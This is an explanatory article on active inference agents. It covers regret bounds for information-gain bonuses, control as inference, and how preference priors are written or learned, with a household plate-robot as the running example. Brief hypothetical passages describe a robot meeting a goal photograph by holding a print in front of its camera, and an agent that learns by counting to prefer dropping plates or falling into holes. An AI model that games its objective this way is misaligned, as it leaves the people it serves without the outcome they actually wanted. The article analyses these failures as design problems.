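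But information gain measures how much the agent learns, not how useful the knowledge is. If both second moves earned 15 in either state, seeing the state would not affect the reward. Going up would still score 21.9, so the agent would give up a reward of 20 for one of 15.

Wei's main theorem bounds the regret of two agents relative to the best possible one. Both plan as though they will make no further observations, although they do update their beliefs as they act. One plans for reward alone, and its regret is at most

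A / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R ε / (1 − γ)².

The other also values information gain, which lowers the bound by

(C + 1) ε / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, R is the size of the largest reward, and ε is the average information gain per step under the best policy. C is an upper limit on how much more often these agents reach a given situation than the best agent does, and A measures how much the reward-only agent's plans differ from the best agent's choices.

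The theorem supports the bonus only weakly, because a smaller upper bound on regret doesn't prove that the regret is smaller. The bounds are also very loose. With γ = 0.9, R = 1, C = 1 and ε = 2, and leaving out the term with A, the bound falls from 360 to 320, but with rewards between −1 and 1, no agent could have a regret of more than 20.

Wei calls the bounds conservative and their assumptions pessimistic. One assumption is that every step brings at least 2 nats of information, about as much as narrowing seven equally likely possibilities to one. A robot clearing a familiar table would learn far less per step. Another is that the designer has made the preferences strong enough that the reward from new observations outweighs the information still to be gained.

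Whether the bonus helps also depends on the planner. Sophisticated inference already takes future observations into account, so it values going up at 30 without the bonus. Adding the bonus of 6.9 counts the same information twice, and where the information is useless, the bonus alone can cause a wrong choice. Wei notes that the agent may then collect too much information and neglect its task. A recursive planner therefore needs a large λ, while a planner that fixes its actions in advance, like the 2020 agent's, may do better with a smaller one.

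### Putting the goal in the likelihood

*Control as inference*, a related approach from reinforcement learning, also treats planning as inference but uses no preference prior over observations. It adds a variable for whether each time step was "optimal", and sets the probability that the step was optimal to exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. The agent then infers which actions it would probably have taken if every step had been optimal. Since the logarithm of exp(r) is r, the agent's score for a plan contains the expected reward.

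A probability can't be greater than 1, so the rewards must not be positive. If the rewards run from 0 to 1, the designer can subtract 1 from all of them, which gives an original reward of 1 a probability of 1 and an original reward of 0 a probability of 0.37. This requires an upper limit on the reward, but overestimating the limit does no harm, because subtracting 100 instead of 1 lowers the score of every plan of the same length equally.

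This method can favour a risky action over a certain one with higher expected reward. Suppose a third grip earns 0.66 for certain, just above the risky grip's average of 0.65. With 1 subtracted from each reward, the probability of optimality is 0.71 for the third grip and 0.75 for the risky one. An agent that assumes success will therefore favour the risky grip, because it also infers that the good outcome must have happened. The usual remedy is to stop the agent from changing its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. It then ranks the grips by expected reward and picks the third.

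*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the main difference between the two approaches to where they put the goal. Active inference puts it in the prior over observations, while control as inference puts it in a likelihood, the probability of optimality given a state and action. Putting the goal in the prior adds an information gain term to the objective, so the agent seeks out what it doesn't know. With the goal in the likelihood, the objective encourages exploration only by rewarding variety in the agent's actions, which amounts to exploring at random.

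The two approaches can also treat noise in opposite ways. If an agent using control as inference can't see the full state, its objective includes a term that favours states with predictable observations. Millidge explains in the thesis that this term arises because control as inference keeps an accurate observation model alongside the likelihood that encodes the goal. An agent that matches a preference prior by KL divergence, like the 2020 agent, favours noisy observations if its model learns their variance.

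Using one biased model for everything could also make the agent's predictions too optimistic. If the plate robot predicted with a model in which high rewards are probable, it might expect a reward for leaving the plates on the table. The 2020 agent avoids this by training its reward model only on rewards it has received and using the prior only to score plans. Millidge and colleagues defend the same separation in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*

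Several papers find that active inference and control as inference are closely related. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control with incomplete observations. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) places both approaches in a general framework, where priors over outcomes and optimality variables are two ways to implement the same relation between beliefs and preferences. Researchers can use these results to carry methods from one approach to the other, but a designer must still decide which rewards to prefer and how strongly.

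*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines elements of both. Its model of the future contains an accurate observation model and a separate factor for the distribution over preferred observations. The agent chooses actions by ordinary inference in this model, without an explicit reward function. If both factors were Gaussians with variance 1, averaging over the possible observations would leave a factor proportional to exp(−(m − f)²/4). The agent would again favour predictions close to m over higher ones, so its designer would still have to choose m.

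## Learning the preference prior, and choosing what it ranges over

A preference prior can range over observations, the agent's internal states or rewards, and the agent can learn it from demonstrations or from its own experience instead of having a designer write it by hand. The household could give the plate robot a photograph of a full rack as its goal, or let the robot learn a goal from watching people clear the table. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) survey these options for active inference agents built from neural networks. They add that for many practical applications, nobody yet knows how to define an artificial agent's preferences.

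### Rewards, images and latent states

A prior over rewards is the simplest to write because a reward is a single number, and researchers can reuse the rewards that come with existing test environments. Somebody still has to produce those rewards, and Mazzaglia and colleagues judge that the approach works well only in well-engineered environments. It also fits awkwardly with active inference, because a reward signal is specific to one environment, while the theory treats preferences as the agent's own, which it would pursue in any environment.

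With a prior over images, the household only has to supply a photograph, and the robot looks for plans whose predicted images match it. Few active inference agents work this way, because images contain so many numbers that they are hard to match. Suppose a missing plate changes 300 of the 12,288 numbers in a small colour image by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each number has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, centred on its value in the photograph, the missing plate reduces the log prior by ½ × 300 × 0.5² = 37.5. If the evening light lowers every number by 0.1, the log prior falls by 61.4, so the robot would gain more by switching on a lamp than by fetching the plate.

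A photograph also specifies too much. It shows particular plates in particular slots, so the robot might take out a correctly loaded plate because its pattern doesn't match the photograph. *R-AIF* rejects goal images for its robot tasks because the goal varies. Tampering could also produce a perfect match, for example by holding a print of the photograph in front of the camera.

With a prior over latent states, the robot encodes the goal photograph and prefers latent states close to the result. This can solve the lighting problem, because the goal won't depend on lighting if the encoder discards it. But if the encoder also discards hairline cracks, a rack of cracked plates will match the goal as well as a rack of intact ones. A print of the photograph held in front of the lens may match as well, unless the latent state represents that something is covering the lens.

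Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states mathematically safer, because every distribution over states is compatible with the observation model. They also show that, if both kinds of preference share that model, a plan's penalty measured over states is never lower than its penalty measured over observations. Suppose the robot saw a crack in a plate when lifting it, but the crack is invisible once the plate is in the rack. A prior over states gives a probability of 0.99 to an intact plate in the rack and 0.01 to a cracked one. The penalty for loading the cracked plate is 4.61 under this prior but zero under the corresponding prior over images, because the camera will show exactly the preferred image.

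In practice, preferences may still be easier to define over observations than over latent states. An agent has no latent states until it has learned a model, and those of a neural network are hard to interpret, so a designer can rarely write a preference over them directly.

### Hard, soft and intermediate goals

A preference prior can be narrow or wide, and it can stay the same throughout a task or change at every step. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tested both choices on a 3 by 3 grid. The agents started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right. They always knew which tile they were on, but they had to learn what each action did. Of the 256 possible plans, six reach the goal.

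A *hard goal* puts nearly all the preferred probability on one tile. A *soft goal* spreads it out, with more on tiles near the goal. Agents with *intermediate goals* had a sequence of preferences, a different one for each step, that traced a route, while the other agents had the same preference at every step. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes.

With hard intermediate goals, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft intermediate goals they took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally late in training. Agents without intermediate goals learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50. After that, at least 60 per cent of them succeeded in most episodes. Those with soft goals spent 15 per cent of their time at the goal and those with hard goals 14.2 per cent. (The maximum is 20 per cent, because even a direct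 route reaches the goal only at the last of five steps.)

Torresan and colleagues trace the failures to plans that the agents had rarely tried. Suppose a hard goal gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. On a familiar four-step route, an agent predicts with certainty that it will spend three steps on other tiles, with a penalty of 4.61 each, and the last step on the goal, with a penalty of 0.08, for a total of 13.90. If the agent can't predict where an untried plan leads, it might give every tile a probability of one ninth at each step. The penalty is then 1.91 per step, or 7.62 in total, so the untried plan scores better than the route that reaches the goal.

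This happens because the agents try to match the prior, and KL divergence favours uncertain predictions. If they used the expected log-preference instead, the penalty would be 13.90 for the familiar plan and 16.41 for the untried one. Intermediate goals also remove the problem, because the preferred tile moves along the route and the familiar plan's penalty is then only 0.33. Torresan and colleagues also suggest softer goals, but their results offer little support for this, since the soft-goal agents did only slightly better overall and had a deeper drop at around episode 50.

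The agents without intermediate goals still succeeded most of the time, because they chose each action by adding up its support across all 256 plans rather than following the single best one. Trying a bad plan also teaches an agent where it leads. An agent in the grid loses only one episode this way, but one in a kitchen could break a plate.

Intermediate goals also have drawbacks. Agents with these goals settled on one route and learned less about the effects of their actions. Agents without them found all six routes, so they might cope better if one were blocked, though Torresan and colleagues did not test this. To write intermediate goals, the designer must also already know a good route. In a kitchen, that could mean specifying where the arm should be at every moment.

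Torresan and colleagues compare hard goals to rare rewards and soft goals to frequent ones, and they regard specifying the prior as equivalent to designing a reward function. Their experiment covers only preferences over states, in an environment where the agent can see the state. They leave learned preferences, and preferences over images and rewards, to future work.

### Preferences learned from demonstrations

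A demonstration can supply intermediate goals that nobody has written down. *Bayesian policy selection using active inference* (Çatal et al., 2019) takes this approach in a version of Mountain Car where the agent observes the car's position but not its speed. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe work of this kind as using a model to infer latent states from preferred observations, and then treating those states as the preferred ones.

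Mountain Car shows why a single fixed goal can be a poor guide. A prior centred on the goal penalizes backing away from it, which is the first thing the car needs to do. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, therefore made the preference depend on the present situation. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert play, so that it gives the probability p̃(o_{t+1} | o_t) of what an expert would observe next. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward

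log p̃(o_{t+1} | o_t) + log [ q(s_{t+1} | o_{t+1}) / p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ].

The first term is high when the agent observes what an expert would have observed. The second compares the state the agent infers after the observation with the state it predicted beforehand, and it encourages exploration.

The first term also rewards habits that don't matter. Suppose a person carries plates to the left of the kettle 80 per cent of the time and to the right 20 per cent. The robot's reward for going left is then higher by log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, although the household doesn't care which way the plates go.

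Shin and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs. In Mountain Car, agents with a hand-set preference for the goal learned very little, while those with the learned preference solved the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the hand-set preference only slowed learning. Shin and colleagues did not test a hand-set preference in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, because it was unclear what the preference should be. The exploration term made little difference in any of the tasks, and in CartPole the agents learned faster at first without it.

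In Mountain Car and CartPole, their method beat maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each situation, did about as well as their method in Mountain Car and Acrobot and better in CartPole. On these tasks, there was little reason to learn a preference if the expert's actions were available. But learning the preference requires only the expert's observations, which would help if, for example, a person demonstrates with two hands and the robot has one gripper.

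*R-AIF* applies a learned preference to camera images and robot arms. Its agent has a world model like Dreamer's and a second model that generates the next preferred latent state. The second model's training data include a few demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. After each episode, a program gives every step a weight. In a successful episode, the weights are positive, highest at the moment of success and smaller further back. In a failed episode, they are negative and largest in magnitude at the end. Training moves the generated states towards states with positive weights and away from those with negative ones.

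The agent then learns, in imagination, to reach states that resemble the preferred ones. Each imagined step earns the predicted reward plus a similarity score between −1 and 1. In most of the tasks, the reward is −1 until the agent succeeds, so the reward alone can't show which of two early steps is better. If one step has a similarity of 0.8 and another has 0.1, their totals are −0.2 and −0.9. The agent also subtracts information gain, whereas the 2020 agent adds it. Small bonuses for varied actions and uncertain predictions make this agent explore.

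The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes for seven of the 16 tasks, averaged over four runs.

| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 100% | 80% |
| Pull a lever | 100% | 70% |
| Push an object | 60% | 10% |
| Pick up and place an object | 10% | 0% |
| Open a door (second simulator) | 100% | 0% |
| Lift a block (second simulator) | 40% | 0% |

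R-AIF succeeded more often than DreamerV3 on nine tasks and equally often on the other seven. Two older active inference agents never beat it. The differences are largest on tasks where success by chance is rare, where demonstrations should help most. However, the paper describes demonstration data only for R-AIF, which had about 22 episodes for Mountain Car, six for the tasks in one robot simulator and 40 for those in the other. If the other agents had none, some of R-AIF's advantage may come from having extra data and not from turning that data into a preference.

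### Preferences learned from experience

An agent can also learn preferences without a teacher. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, simulated a frozen lake of 3 by 3 squares, with a Frisbee in one of two places and a hole in the other. When they set the prior by hand to make reaching the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as falling in the hole, the agent averaged 99.9 out of 100. With no preferences it scored 50, because finding either the Frisbee or the hole reveals where the other is.

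They then let the agent learn its preferences by counting. Every outcome starts with a count of 1, and the count rises by 1 each time the outcome occurs. The preferred probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability distributions.)

Suppose the plate robot counts three outcomes, a plate in the rack, on the table or on the floor, and starts each count at 1. In its first seven attempts it puts one plate in the rack and drops six, so the counts are 2, 1 and 7. Its prior now gives the rack a probability of 0.2 and the floor 0.7, so the robot prefers the floor by 1.25 nats. It therefore has a reason to drop the next plate, which would raise the floor's count further. After 90 more drops the counts are 2, 1 and 97, and 96 plates would have to reach the rack before the robot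 preferred it.

The frozen lake agents behaved similarly. Some fell into the hole early on, couldn't leave, and came to prefer it after observing it for the rest of the episode. Others happened to find the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When the agent was also learning how its observations depended on its location, it explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues describe such an agent as concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". Sajid and others returned to learned preferences in the 2021 paper *Exploration and Preference Satisfaction Trade-off in Reward-Free Learning*.

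They defend this by arguing that the outcomes an agent learns to prefer are ones it can achieve, and that achievable outcomes support its viability in that environment. In active inference, the ultimate goal is to persist over time as the same kind of thing, and an agent that reliably seeks holes meets that goal. They accept that developing "ulterior motives" is clearly undesirable if the task is to maximize a specified reward.

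The defence is somewhat convincing for animals. An animal that often has a body temperature of 37°C has survived at that temperature, and evolution has removed many preferences that would be fatal. But a frequent outcome can be unhealthy even for an animal, and a robot whose battery often ran flat would learn to prefer a flat battery.

The defence fails for a different reason when a machine is built to serve people. The plate robot can keep running for years while it drops plates, so its survival is not evidence that its preferences are good for the household. The household could make survival depend on good preferences by switching off robots that drop plates and copying those that don't, but it would then be choosing the preferences itself.

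Preferences also affect what an agent learns about the world. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) studied a simulated agent with several bodily needs and varied how much weight its preferences gave each one. An agent committed to one need visited a narrower range of bodily states, so it learned about the others less often. The change helped in environments where the original agent struggled, but reduced survival where it already coped. If an agent also learned its preferences by counting, this narrower experience would in turn shape what it prefers.

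### One symbol for expecting and wanting

Counting is a sensible way to estimate how often something happens, but it causes trouble when the agent treats the estimate as a goal. The notation of active inference makes that step easy to miss. Champion and colleagues point out that the literature often writes preferences as P(o; C), where C stands for the preference parameters, and the probability of an observation under the agent's model m as P(o | m). Some papers drop both C and m, so P(o) can mean either what the agent wants or what it expects. In 2019, Parr and Friston explicitly equated the two.

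If an agent used one distribution for both purposes, its preferences would distort its perception. Suppose the robot's camera shows the correct scene 95 per cent of the time, and the true chance that a plate is in the rack is 10 per cent. After an image of an empty rack, the probability of a plate should fall to 0.6 per cent. If the robot instead starts from its preference, which gives a plate in the rack a probability of 90 per cent, the same image lowers that probability only to 32 per cent. The robot might then stop working with the rack still empty.

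Champion and colleagues give the two distributions separate names. The *forecast* distribution predicts future states and observations from the agent's current beliefs and its model. The *target* distribution contains the states and observations that the agent wants to reach. Planning compares the two, and preferences never enter the forecast. They think the confusion occurs mostly in older presentations. They also discuss work by Friston and others on a special case, with almost no random fluctuations, in which the two distributions might coincide.

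The 2020 agent already keeps its predictions separate from its preferences. This stops the preferences from influencing the predictions, but a learned prior still derives its preferences from data about what has happened. The frozen lake agents could therefore keep two separate distributions and still come to prefer the hole.

Counting can also produce a target that no plan could reach, a possibility Champion and colleagues leave open. In their two-state example, the preferred observation appears at most 60 per cent of the time. If it happens to appear in all of the first five observations, counting gives it a preferred probability of 6/7, or 86 per cent.

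### What a learned prior leaves to the designer

In the experiments with demonstrations, somebody still had to define success, even though the prior was learned. Shin and colleagues took their expert play from a public collection of agents trained by reinforcement learning. *R-AIF* trained its own experts the same way and gave them access to the full state. The priors in both studies therefore derive from reward functions that programmers wrote. R-AIF also needs a signal that marks each success, and it still adds the environment's reward to its score.

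A prior can be learned from human demonstrations without a reward function, but somebody has to choose the recordings. Suppose the household records 20 evenings, and on 12 of them a dirty pan stays on the stove. A prior learned from all 20 would give leaving the pan there a probability of 0.6. The recordings don't show whether people wanted the pan to soak or were too tired to wash it. Somebody could keep only the evenings that went well, but they would have to decide whether an evening with a pan left on the stove went well. People who rate clips or photograph finished racks have to make the same kind of judgment.

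Learning the prior turns the problem of specifying a preference into one of choosing data. This can still help, because many people who could not write a preference over arm positions can record themselves clearing a table. In Mountain Car, the demonstrations showed that the car should back up first, which the hand-set goal did not.

The household can also partly check what the robot has learned to prefer. R-AIF can decode its preferred latent states into images, so a person could look at them before the robot moves a plate. If the images showed the pan still on the stove, the household could remove some recordings and retrain the model. But the images can show only what the latent states contain. If the encoder ignores hairline cracks, the preferred plates will look intact whether or not the robot has learned to prefer intact plates.
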